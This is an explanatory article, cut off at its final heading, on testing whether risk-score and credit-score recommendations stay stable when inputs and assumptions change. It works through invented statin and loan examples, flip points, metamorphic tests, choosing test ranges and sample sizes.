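# Testing whether AI recommendations hold when inputs and assumptions change, in medicine and finance

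## What it means for a recommendation to be robust

Sensitivity analysis means systematically varying a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much its result changes. Engineers, economists and medical researchers have used it for decades on models of rivers, nuclear waste stores and treatments. It also applies to decision-support software, which gives a clinician or a loan officer a score, a ranking or a recommendation, while that person remains responsible for the decision. This software may be a short formula with a handful of variables, a machine-learning model fitted to past cases or, more recently, a language model that processes a written case history. With any of these, the recommendation may depend on an uncertain detail, such as one blood pressure reading or one guess about the cost of a bad loan.

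A recommendation is robust if it stays the same across a stated set of changes that should not alter it. A flip is a change from one recommended option to another.

### From a measurement to a recommendation

Take an invented case. A doctor uses software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and that recommends a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) when the risk is 10% or more. The software needs two facts about the patient, age in years and systolic blood pressure in mmHg, and combines them with fixed weights:

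z = −8 + 0.06 × age + 0.016 × blood pressure

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the score. For a patient of 58 with a reading of 138, z is −2.312 and the score is 9.0%. The 10% is the decision threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes from one option to another. Where to set it depends on how the benefits of treatment weigh against its harms. Since 9.0% is below the threshold, the software recommends no statin.

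A nurse repeats the measurement and gets 146 mmHg. The score rises to 10.1% and the recommendation flips. The reading at which it flips, about 145 mmHg, is called the flip point. The table compares this patient with two others, also invented, whose readings change by the same amount.

| Age | Score at 138 mmHg | Score at 146 mmHg | Recommendation | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.3% | 3.7% | No statin both times | 213 mmHg |
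| 58 | 9.0% | 10.1% | No statin, then statin | 145 mmHg |
| 70 | 16.9% | 18.8% | Statin both times | 100 mmHg |

The 70-year-old's score moved most, but the recommendation stayed the same. A small change in the score can change the recommendation only when the score is near the threshold. *The statistical approach in trial-based economic evaluations matters*, a health economics paper that compares 14 statistical approaches, uses "value sensitivity" for movement in the estimate and "decision sensitivity" for movement in the conclusion. A person choosing a treatment cares mainly about decision sensitivity.

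Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a general definition of robustness with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that somebody changes. The domain is the range of those changes, and the tolerance is the amount of movement in the target that is still acceptable. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

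distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ tolerance

For the 58-year-old patient, the target is the recommendation, the modifier is the blood pressure reading, and the tolerance is zero because any change in the recommendation counts as a failure. The recommendation is robust over a domain from 133 to 143 mmHg but not over one from 130 to 146, even though the patient and the software are the same. A claim that a recommendation is robust is therefore definite only if it gives the range.

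### Inputs and assumptions

An input is a fact about the case that somebody gives the model. An assumption is something the recommendation depends on that is not a fact about the case, such as a cost, a threshold, a causal claim or a modelling choice.

*Determining the Best Treatment for Coronal Angular Deformity of the Knee Joint* is a decision analysis of operations that straighten a child's leg by holding back growth on one side of the knee. Surgeons can do this with screws or a plate. The child's age and knee angle are inputs because they are facts about the child. Each operation's complication rate is an uncertain assumption, since published rates ranged from 0% to 33.3% for the screws and from 0% to 27.8% for the plate. The analysts therefore varied each rate from 0% to 100% and looked for the value at which the preferred operation changed.

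In another invented example, this one from finance, a lender's software refuses a loan when the probability of default exceeds 8%. The inputs are an applicant's income and existing debts. For one applicant they give a probability of 7%, so the software approves the loan. The 8% threshold rests on an assumption about how much of the money the lender recovers after a default. If the lender comes to expect a smaller recovery and lowers the threshold to 6%, the software refuses the loan, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

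Errors in inputs and errors in assumptions call for different remedies. An input error usually affects one person, and it can be checked: a clinician can measure blood pressure again, and a loan officer can ask for another payslip. A wrong assumption affects every case at once, and only research or a judgement about values can settle it. The technical literature does not make this distinction. Saltelli (2019) groups parameters and all other varied assumptions together as "input factors". *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, likewise includes assumptions, constraints and choices of model structure among the inputs an analyst may vary.

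### Accuracy, calibration and confidence

Accuracy is the share of cases with known outcomes that a model gets right. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, says that people typically equate confidence in a model's outputs with confidence in its reliability, and argues for robustness as well. In the clinic, accuracy during development is not enough. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays partly from incidental marks, such as hooks at the edge of the picture, which would mislead it in a hospital with different equipment. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, treat impressive accuracy in training followed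 by failure in deployment as a central problem of the field.

Accuracy still comes first. According to Freiesleben and Grote, a model that does badly even on data like those it learned from has more serious problems than a lack of robustness.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 1,000 patients each receive a score of 9% and about 90 of them go on to have a heart attack or stroke, the software is well calibrated at that score. That doesn't show whether a second blood pressure reading would change the recommendation for any one patient. Robustness also cannot make up for bad calibration. If 120 of the 1,000 have a heart attack or stroke, the software understates the risk, and these patients belong above the 10% threshold. A recommendation based on the 9% score would then be wrong even if it stayed the same when the inputs changed.

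Of the three, a model's confidence in its own output is the easiest to mistake for robustness. The 58-year-old patient has a 9% risk, so the software gives a 91% probability that no heart attack or stroke will occur. Yet a change of 8 mmHg reverses the recommendation, because the threshold is 10%, not 50%. In a more troubling case from machine learning, researchers can add noise to a photograph of a mole, too faint for a person to notice, that makes a model classify the mole as malignant with high confidence. Freiesleben and Grote describe this example, which comes from 2019 work by Finlayson and colleagues.

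Robustness differs from uncertainty, however carefully the uncertainty is stated. An uncertainty estimate weights each possibility by its likelihood, whereas a robustness test treats every change within the domain equally. If a reading of 146 is very improbable for the 58-year-old patient, it will barely affect the uncertainty estimate, but the recommendation will not be robust over any range that includes that reading. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that robustness is most useful for judging a model as a whole and that uncertainty may matter more for individual predictions. That division seems too sharp for decision support, because a flip point belongs to one patient's recommendation and an analyst can find it without assigning probabilities. Their framework also allows individual predictions as a target.

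### The system that never flips

Software that recommends a statin to every adult passes any robustness test, because no change in an adult's readings or age alters its output. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier has no effect on the target, so robustness is trivial.

Software can have this problem and still do well on the other measures. Suppose that 95 of every 100 applicants to a lender repay their loans, and that the lender's software gives each applicant a 95% chance of repayment and approves them all. The software would be 95% accurate and calibrated over the applicants as a whole, and its recommendations would never flip, even though it could not tell one applicant from another.

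Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a completely stable system must give the same recommendation for every input. Suppose the statin software had to follow a rule that a one-month difference in age may never change the recommendation for any patient. It recommends no statin for the 40-year-old, so it must recommend the same at 40 years and one month, and again after each added month. After 360 such steps the patient is 70, and the software must still recommend no statin. If the rule also covers small differences in blood pressure, a chain of small steps connects any two patients, so only a constant recommendation obeys it. This version of the proof needs inputs that can change gradually from one to another, as ages and blood pressures do. Hornischer's main theorem drops that condition and reaches the same conclusion from four general principles about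 trustworthy behaviour.

One weaker demand is that each case have some margin of its own, however thin. Hornischer finds this too weak, because a typical neural network with a cut-off on its score meets it however it was trained. Another is that most nearby cases, weighted by similarity, keep the same output. Hornischer calls this a promising start, and it sensibly allows cases close to the threshold to fail. Any system that treats different patients differently must have such cases. A changed recommendation there is not in itself a defect. It shows the clinician that the case is close, and if the threshold sits where benefits and harms balance, the two options are about equally good.

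A good recommendation must stay the same when irrelevant details change and adapt when relevant ones do. The order in which a case history lists the symptoms should not affect the recommendation, but a newly discovered drug allergy may have to change it substantially. For automated decisions such as loans, Hornischer suggests treating two people as relevantly similar if they differ only in protected attributes such as gender or disability. Several missed payments would be a relevant difference.

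Developers have tested whether a model's predictions change when they should, as well as whether they stay stable. In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues built a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. They manipulated the weights of diagnostic markers to see how the prediction responded and check that it tracked something clinically meaningful. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some of these maps are insensitive to the specifics of the model they are supposed to explain. Freiesleben and Grote cite this as a case where robustness counts against a method.

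The numbers alone don't always show whether a change is relevant. In the statin case, the software's recommendation should change if the patient's blood pressure has really risen by 8 mmHg over the past year, but not if the difference came from a badly fitted cuff.

### Where the practice comes from

One of the two traditions behind robustness testing is sensitivity analysis, which engineers and environmental scientists use to find which factors drive a model's output. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for nonlinear relations. Ronald Fisher formalised the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s, and military planning spread related methods during the Second World War. From the 1980s, cheap computing let analysts run a model on many random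 combinations of inputs. In 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to divide the variance of an output into shares due to each input and to their combinations. Modellers of nuclear waste storage had some of the first dedicated software.

The other tradition compares options and tests whether the preferred one changes. According to *The clinical decision analysis using decision tree*, the term "decision analysis" dates from 1968 and "clinical decision analysis" from 1976, when its proponents brought the method from business into medicine. The analyst draws a tree of possible events, assigns probabilities and values to the branches, calculates the expected result of each option, and finishes with a sensitivity analysis. *The Chronic Kidney Disease Model* gives the field's convention that a model is sensitive to a variable if changing it alters which strategy is preferred or substantially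 shifts the preference between strategies, and robust if it does not. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* describes a related practice, in which analysts change the analysis and record the effect on the conclusions.

Health economics developed a standard set of methods for testing robustness, and *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* uses all of them. One-way analysis sets each input in turn to a high and a low value, probabilistic analysis varies all the inputs together, scenario analysis fixes a particular set of conditions such as a drug price, and threshold analysis finds the value at which the preferred option changes (the flip point). In banking, sensitivity checks are part of model validation, on which American supervisors issued guidance in 2011.

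The traditions have mixed less than one might expect. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that measures of decision sensitivity have long existed but have received little attention in engineering and environmental practice. Razavi and colleagues add that formal studies often address more sophisticated questions than those decision makers care about.

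Varying one factor at a time also remains common, and it can miss a flip. In the statin case, raising the reading from 138 to 143 gives a score of 9.7% and doesn't flip the recommendation. Neither does lowering the threshold to 9.5% while the reading stays at 138. Making both changes does, because the score is then above the threshold. "Global" methods vary the factors jointly so that they can catch such flips. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of highly cited papers, found global methods in 41% of them and one-at-a-time methods in 34%. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. The share with global methods was lowest in pharmacology and toxicology, at about 10%, and in business, management and accounting, at about 20%. Those figures describe published research up to 2017, and the checks that hospitals and banks run on their own software may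 be better or worse.

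## Choosing what to vary, by how much, and what counts as passing

Even a test that varies several factors at once can detect flips in a recommendation only for the factors the tester included, within the ranges the tester chose. These choices, and the definition of a pass, determine much of the result before anyone runs the software. Preparation starts with a list of the inputs and assumptions that could have been different.

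### What could differ

The table lists seven kinds of difference, with invented examples. Measurement error, missing data and wording affect the inputs, and the other four are differences in assumptions.

| What could differ | Heart risk software | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A badly fitted cuff adds 8 mmHg | An applicant rounds up her income |
| Missing data | Nobody recorded the blood pressure, so the software fills in an average | The credit file omits a debt held abroad |
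| Wording | The history has "chest tightness" instead of "chest pain" | The form has "freelance" instead of "self-employed" |
| Training sample | The developer fitted the model to another hospital's patients | The developer fitted the model to loans from boom years |
| Costs and values | The patient minds side effects more than the threshold assumes | The lender recovers less after a default |
| Causal assumptions | The drug helps this patient less than it helped people in the trials | A longer repayment term does not make default less likely |
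| Conditions | A new treatment lowers everyone's risk | Unemployment rises |

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, drew up a similar list from 274 publications. Their eight headings include missing data, changes to inputs, new patient populations and deliberate attacks. They also include errors in the recorded outcomes from which a model learned, which are easy to overlook. Such errors can arise when developers have no confirmed diagnoses and train a model on the treatments doctors chose instead. None of the eight headings covers the costs of treatment or the value patients place on its results, so a developer who worked only from this literature could test a risk score thoroughly without ever questioning the threshold.

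Health economists do test such assumptions. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) advises the Australian government on which medicines to subsidise. PBAC's *3A.9 Uncertainty analysis* (2016) asks companies to vary costs, the time horizon and the source of the quality-of-life values, among other things, and to consider what happens if doctors prescribe the drug more widely than intended. It also forbids them to leave a parameter out because they know too little about it. For economic conditions, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* told American banks to test their models in markets well outside the ordinary. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is a bank supervisor. American supervisors have since replaced this guidance.)

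### What the recommendation should do

For each change on the list, the tester writes down whether the recommendation should stay the same or move in a known direction, or that the expected response is unknown.

Software testers check the first kind of expectation with an invariance test and the second with a directional test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both into CheckList, a method for testing language-processing software. They tried it on commercial programs that label a message as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the label, but it changed the label from Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame." should not make the score more positive, but the same program's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The programs date from late 2019, but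 *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's typing errors and synonym swaps to large language models.

Neither test requires the tester to know the right answer for any case. That matters a great deal in medicine and lending. Nobody can check a ten-year risk score against the outcome for ten years, and a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Both tests come from metamorphic testing, which, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Chen and colleagues proposed for software whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester states a relation between two outputs and checks that relation. If f is the score, x the original case and x′ the same case with a higher blood pressure, the relation might be

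f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For an invariance test the relation is |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε.

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tried this on three models that predict heart disease. They trained the models on a public dataset of 303 patients and tested them on 61 of those patients. All three ranked patients fairly well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how often each model broke the stated relation.

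| Change | Expected score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age up 5 years | Not lower | 0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Blood pressure up 15 mmHg | Not lower | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dl | Not lower | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression up 1.0 | Not lower | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | Unchanged | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

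ST depression is a change in a heart trace that can indicate a shortage of oxygen. The logistic regression, a weighted formula like the one in the statin example, had learned negative weights for cholesterol and ST depression, so its score fell whenever either rose. Its failure rate was below 100% only because falls within the tolerance of 0.01 did not count as failures.

These figures are not reliable rates of faulty predictions. Sex is a known risk factor for heart disease, so a good model may well give a man and a woman different scores, which makes the expectation in the last row doubtful. The data may also be at fault, because the simple formula gets the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression all backwards. A reversed outcome column, with 1 standing for a healthy patient, would produce the same pattern.

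Wu and colleagues plan two checks that could expose such problems. Two or three intensive-care doctors would review each relation, and the researchers would revise or drop it if fewer than 80% agreed, so one objection would be enough. They would also compare each expected direction with real patient records. They had done neither check for the pilot. The comparison with records could mislead, because patients with alarming readings often get more treatment and may then do better than patients with milder readings.

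For many changes, there is no settled view of whether or how the recommendation should change. For example, a patient may turn out to have a second illness that raises the risk of a heart attack but also makes side effects more likely, or a loan applicant may leave a steady job for a better-paid one on probation. A tester should still run these cases and show the results to a clinician or credit officer, but can't count them as passes or failures. A tester who invents an expectation for them will report faults that may not exist.

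### Setting the range

Repeat measurements are the best guide to how far an input might be wrong. Suppose nurses measure the blood pressure of 50 patients twice, a week apart. The differences between the two readings average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of second readings fall within 1.96 × 10, or roughly 20 mmHg, of the first. For a patient with a reading of 138 mmHg, the AI's recommendation should therefore be tested with readings from 118 to 158 mmHg.

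A range that is too narrow or too wide can mislead. If the tester varies the three statin patients' readings by 5 mmHg either way, no recommendation flips, but the software passes only because the range is so narrow. At 20 mmHg, the 58-year-old's recommendation flips. At 40 mmHg, the 70-year-old's flips too, but this clinic would almost never see two readings that far apart, so it would be unfair to count that flip against the software.

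For an assumption that comes from research, such as how much a drug reduces risk, PBAC asks for a range based on a statistical interval such as the 95% confidence interval. This range covers chance variation in the study, but not the possibility that the study's patients differed from the ones who will get the drug, or that the model's structure is wrong. PBAC wants companies to address those doubts by rerunning the analysis under alternative assumptions.

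When there are no data, the range to test has to come from judgment. Pannell Discussions, an economics website, suggests choosing low and high values that would occur about one year in five or one in ten, then widening the range a bit because people often fail to allow for unexpected events. PBAC likewise asks for a broad range when there is very little information. Asking one colleague for a guess is a weak method. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) covers formal procedures for obtaining expert estimates for healthcare decisions.

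Varying every input by the same percentage is a common shortcut, but it can make a precisely known input look uncertain. In the statin example, changing the 58-year-old's age by 20%, or 11.6 years, gives scores from 4.7% to 16.6%, while changing blood pressure by 20% gives scores from only 6.0% to 13.3%. Age looks like the more serious source of doubt, even though the clinic knows the patient's date of birth. *The Application and Implications of Novel Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Methods* warns that tornado diagrams, the bar charts analysts use to rank inputs by how much they change the result, can mislead. It also discusses methods that make results easier to interpret when the ranges are arbitrary.

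### Inputs that must move together

Some inputs must change together. For example, a loan applicant who earns $40,000 a year and pays $12,000 a year on her debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. If a tester raises her income to $50,000, the tester must also lower the ratio to 24%. Otherwise the software receives an applicant who cannot exist and who resembles no one in its training data. If its recommendation then changes, the failure comes from the test, and the lender learns nothing about real customers.

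The same mistake can reverse a comparison of treatments. Suppose the risk of a heart attack is between 8% and 12% without a drug and between 6% and 9% with it. An analyst who varies the two risks separately will at some point combine 8% without the drug and 9% with it, and the drug will appear to cause heart attacks. PBAC prefers analysts to vary the untreated risk and apply a relative effect to it. If the drug cuts risk by a quarter, the treated risk is 6% when the untreated risk is 8%, and 9% when it is 12%. The analyst then varies the relative effect over its own interval, and the drug looks harmful only if that interval includes an increase in risk.

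One test that Wu and colleagues propose for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, changes related signs together by raising heart rate and lowering blood pressure. They also exclude impossible values, such as a systolic blood pressure outside 80 to 220 mmHg. Separate limits on each value can still allow impossible combinations. For example, a systolic pressure of 90 and a diastolic pressure of 110 are each possible, but they can't occur together because systolic pressure is the highest pressure in each pulse.

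Impossible values do reach real software, for example when somebody types an extra digit or enters a temperature in Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius. A separate test should check that the software rejects such entries and prompts the user to correct them.

### Fixing the pass criterion

Briggs (1995) complained that "robustness" and "plausible range" were ill-defined. A tester can therefore choose the definitions after seeing the result. For example, a tester who already knows that the 58-year-old's recommendation flips at a change of 7 mmHg can choose a range of 6 mmHg and report that the recommendation is robust. To prevent this, the tester should write down the range, the kinds of case, the number of cases and the highest acceptable failure rate before the first run.

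The criterion also has to define failure. Wu and colleagues allow the score to move by up to 0.05, or five percentage points, in an invariance test. Under that rule, the 58-year-old's score could rise from 9% to 13% because somebody reordered the symptoms, and the software would pass even though the recommendation had flipped. For the 70-year-old, whose score is 16.9%, a rise of six points would fail the same test without changing the treatment. Tests of decision support need to count flipped recommendations, and score changes are useful mainly as an early warning.

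The acceptable failure rate depends on the kind of change. If the change is irrelevant, such as reordering the symptoms, the tester can reasonably require that no recommendations flip. Measurement error will always flip some cases close to the threshold, so the tester can set a maximum share of cases that may flip, or require the software to warn the clinician when a reading is close to the threshold. With a language model, the criterion must also allow for answers that differ between identical runs.

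A failure rate means little without the number of cases tested. In another part of their pilot, Wu and colleagues deliberately reversed the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and retrained the models. The measure of ranking hardly changed. In the blood pressure test, the recorded failure rate dropped to 0% because the filter for impossible values had excluded all 61 patients, leaving no one to test. A dashboard that displayed only the failure rate would have made the faulty models look perfect. Wu and colleagues explain that the empty test is not a pass and treat it as a sign of the fault.

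### How many cases to test

Suppose a tester reorders the symptoms in 300 independent cases and finds no flips. The true flip rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 cases is (1 − p)^300. This probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 cases produces a flip, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n for n cases without a flip. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A stricter convention, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, raises the bound for 300 cases to 1.2%.

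The rule gives the size of the test in advance. A hospital that will accept a flip rate of 5% needs 60 cases without a flip, while one that will accept only 0.1% needs 3,000. The upper bound rises if flips occur, to about 1.6% for one flip in 300 cases and about 2.6% for three. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximate formulas for a confidence interval fail when there are no events, and that researchers often leave the interval out.

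The cases must be independent and resemble those the software will handle. Ten rewordings of each of 30 case histories make 300 runs but not 300 independent cases, because if a history is far from the threshold, its recommendation will probably stay the same in all ten. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. If only 60 of the 300 patients are over 80, the upper bound for that group is 5%.

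The bound also doesn't cover changes that the tester never tried. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A tester who tries one new blood pressure for each patient has looked less thoroughly than one who searches the whole range, although both may report no flips in 300 cases.

Sampling is unnecessary when inspecting a model's formula is enough to prove that a relation always holds. The logistic regression in Wu and colleagues' pilot never broke the age relation in 61 patients, which by the rule of three leaves an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of violations. But its weight for age was positive, so a higher age must always raise its score.

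### What a failure should trigger

A hospital or bank that has paid for software and announced a launch date has a motive to explain away a failure. The FDIC's guidance therefore called for managers to have a clear plan for using test results. It listed four responses to a model that proved unstable or inaccurate in some circumstances: change the model, rely on it less, limit its use, or develop a new approach. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to block the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until they were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model.

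The right response depends on the kind of failure. If a weight has the wrong sign, the developer can find the cause and correct it. If recommendations flip only when blood pressure readings are near the threshold, the software may be sound, and the clinic can rely on it less in those cases by having a nurse repeat the measurement. If the flips cluster among patients over 80, the hospital can switch off recommendations for that group, but someone then has to check that they stay off in daily use. Flips across many kinds of cases with no common cause are a reason to look for a different model.

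Banks sometimes deal with an uncertain model by making its inputs more pessimistic. The FDIC allowed this but warned that the effect in a complex model may not be obvious. A lender that assumes every applicant earns 10% less than stated protects itself against overstated incomes, but it also harms the truthful applicants it refuses as a result. In the statin case, neither direction is cautious, because assuming a higher risk leads to more unnecessary treatment and assuming a lower one leads to more missed treatment.

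The plan should also name who decides. The FDIC wanted validation done by people with no stake in the result and with the authority to challenge developers and users. It observed that users are less likely to question a model when its output favours them.

Sometimes the test is wrong because it used an impossible case or a wrong expectation. The reviewers should then correct it and record the reason, and they should check the tests that the software passed just as carefully. After any repair to the model, the tester needs new cases. A developer who has seen the 300 original cases can adjust the software until none of them flips, after which the rule of three no longer applies to them.

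## Varying the inputs of a risk or credit score

Once a tester has fixed the ranges and the pass criterion, there are four common ways to vary the inputs of a numerical score. They differ in how many runs of the software they need and in which flips they can find. The invented patient in this section has three inputs instead of two:

log-odds = −10.0 + 0.07 × age + 0.02 × systolic pressure + 0.18 × cholesterol

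Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk, and the logistic function converts them back into a risk. The patient is 60, with a blood pressure of 140 mmHg and cholesterol of 5.0 mmol/L, which gives log-odds of −2.1 and a risk of 10.9%. The software recommends treatment at a risk of 10% or more, a threshold based on a judgement about benefits and harms. A 10% risk corresponds to log-odds of −2.197, so the patient's log-odds are only 0.097 above the threshold.

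The clinic knows the patient's age, so only the two measurements are in doubt. Suppose their errors have standard deviations (SDs) of 8 mmHg and 0.35 mmol/L.

### One input at a time

The tester runs the software on the recorded values, moves one input to a low and then a high value while the others stay put, returns it to its recorded value, and goes on to the next. With steps of one SD, the results are:

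| Input changed | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure (132 or 148 mmHg) | 9.4%, no treatment | 12.6%, treatment |
| Cholesterol (4.65 or 5.35 mmol/L) | 10.3%, treatment | 11.5%, treatment |

Changing one input at a time takes two runs per input plus the original run, so the two inputs here need five runs and a credit score with 20 inputs needs 41. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed.

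Varying one input at a time misses combinations of changes that reverse the recommendation. A 3 mmHg fall in blood pressure alone gives a risk of 10.3%, and a 0.3 mmol/L fall in cholesterol alone gives 10.4%, so neither changes the recommendation. Together they give 9.85%, which reverses it. Blood pressure alone would have to fall by 4.9 mmHg to reverse the recommendation, and cholesterol alone by 0.54 mmol/L. If the tester's ranges stop just short of those two values, no single change reverses the recommendation, but about one in eight of the possible combinations does.

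Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument for this. If every input is rescaled so that its range has length one, two inputs form a square, three form a cube, and ten form a ten-dimensional cube. A tester who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the square and 52% of the three-dimensional cube, but only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional one. The other 99.75% of combinations go untested, which Saltelli (2016) compared to "a state of total blindness" about the model.

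That is too strong for some models. The share of the cube outside the ball isn't the probability of missing a flip, and a model's behaviour in the corners may be easy to predict. In the example, the log-odds are a weighted sum, so five runs are enough to work out both weights, and addition then gives the score for any combination. A tester who records only whether each run flipped the recommendation will still miss the joint flip, because the log-odds change smoothly but the recommendation changes only at the threshold. Addition may give the wrong score for a neural network or a set of decision trees, because the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others.

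The 2019 published version of *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* examined how often researchers use one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis on models it doesn't suit. Saltelli and colleagues took the most cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields and kept 280 of them. They could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers, and in 61% it was clearly nonlinear. Of the 64 papers in medicine, 30 had a one-at-a-time analysis and 26 had a global one. Of the 18 in economics and finance, eight had a one-at-a-time analysis and five had a global one.

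The review gives several figures for bad practice. It classes 34% of papers as one-at-a-time, while its abstract puts the share that fail to explore the inputs properly at 42%, and its conclusion puts the share that used inadequate methods at up to 65%. If every model of unclear form were linear, the share would still be over 20%. It would be unwise to quote any of these figures alone, but even the lowest is high for papers that other researchers copy.

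The reviewers offer several explanations for the habit of varying one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, and varying many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model. The reviewers consider such crashes useful because they expose bugs. A proper analysis may also produce a range of results so wide that whoever commissioned the work would rather not see it. The reviewers argue that a simple sensitivity analysis would have shown that the formula banks used to price complex mortgage derivatives before the subprime crisis was fragile, but they question whether the people in charge of the formula wanted to know.

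### Searching for the nearest flip point

A tester can look for the flip point directly instead of trying fixed values. If the formula is known, dividing the margin of 0.097 by the pressure weight of 0.02 gives the change needed, 4.9 mmHg. If the formula is secret, the tester can repeatedly halve the range that contains the flip point. For example, if the software recommends treatment at 140 mmHg but not at 130, the tester tries 135, finds no treatment, and then tries 137.5. Ten runs narrow the range from 10 mmHg to about 0.01.

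The search also works on a model's internal numbers. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) studied a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia in intensive-care patients on ventilators. The clinician withholds antibiotics below 12%, starts them above 64%, and orders more tests in between. One patient had a probability of 13.4% on the fourth day, so the recommendation was to test. The model's builders had assumed that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white cell count. The recommendation for this patient would change to withholding antibiotics if that figure were below 67.6%, and few experts could defend an estimate to within 2.4 percentage points.

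Charitos and van der Gaag also show that a single search for a flip point may not be enough. In a model that follows a patient over several days, the same assumption enters the calculation repeatedly. The probability can rise and then fall as the assumed value increases, so the recommendation may flip, flip back, and flip again. A credit model built from decision trees can also flip its recommendation more than once as income rises. A tester who closes in on one flip point will miss the others, so it is worth testing a coarse grid of values over the whole range first.

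With several inputs, the question becomes which combination of small changes is just enough to flip the recommendation. This is an optimisation problem. If Δp and Δc are the changes in pressure and cholesterol, the tester looks for the smallest value of

(Δp / 8)² + (Δc / 0.35)²

such that 0.02 × Δp + 0.18 × Δc = −0.097.

The recommendation flips if pressure falls by 4.2 mmHg and the second input falls by 0.07 mmol/L. That point is 0.57 SDs from the recorded values, slightly closer than the flip point for pressure alone, which is 0.61 SDs away.

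Dividing each change by its SD keeps the result from depending on the laboratory's choice of units. Without this step, the calculation treats 1 mmHg and 1 mmol/L as equally large, and the "nearest" flip point is a fall of 0.53 mmol/L in cholesterol with almost no change in pressure. That flip point is 1.5 SDs away and points the clinic to the wrong measurement. If the laboratory reported cholesterol in mg/dl, the same unscaled calculation would instead point to pressure.

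*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) sets up the same problem for a neural network that labels a case cancerous or noncancerous, and solves it numerically. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), finding the closest flip point for one case took less than a second on a 2017 laptop, and an auditor can process many cases in parallel. The paper also defines constrained flip points. In the treatment example, a sensible constraint is to keep the patient's age at 60.

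Shortcuts for measuring how far the inputs must change to alter a recommendation tend to make it look more stable than it is. One shortcut is to measure the distance to the most similar case that received the other recommendation. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this can overestimate the distance to the boundary, where the recommendation changes. A lender who compares a refused applicant with the most similar approved one will often find an income gap of several thousand dollars, when a few hundred more would have been enough for approval.

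A flip point also needs to be compared with the plausible error in the input. Wadekar and Reiter (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions*, make this comparison for a formula that predicts American presidential elections from income growth. For 2024 it predicted that the challenger would win. They added progressively larger errors to the growth figure and found that the prediction became "unclear" once true growth was 0.88 percentage points higher than recorded, and switched to the incumbent at 2.62 points. They put the plausible error at no more than 0.73 points and concluded that the prediction was reasonably safe. But they based that limit on how much growth had varied over the four years, which doesn't measure how inaccurate the statistics were. The limit is only 0.15 points below the level at which the prediction became unclear, so their conclusion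 depends heavily on how they estimated the error.

### Changing all the inputs together

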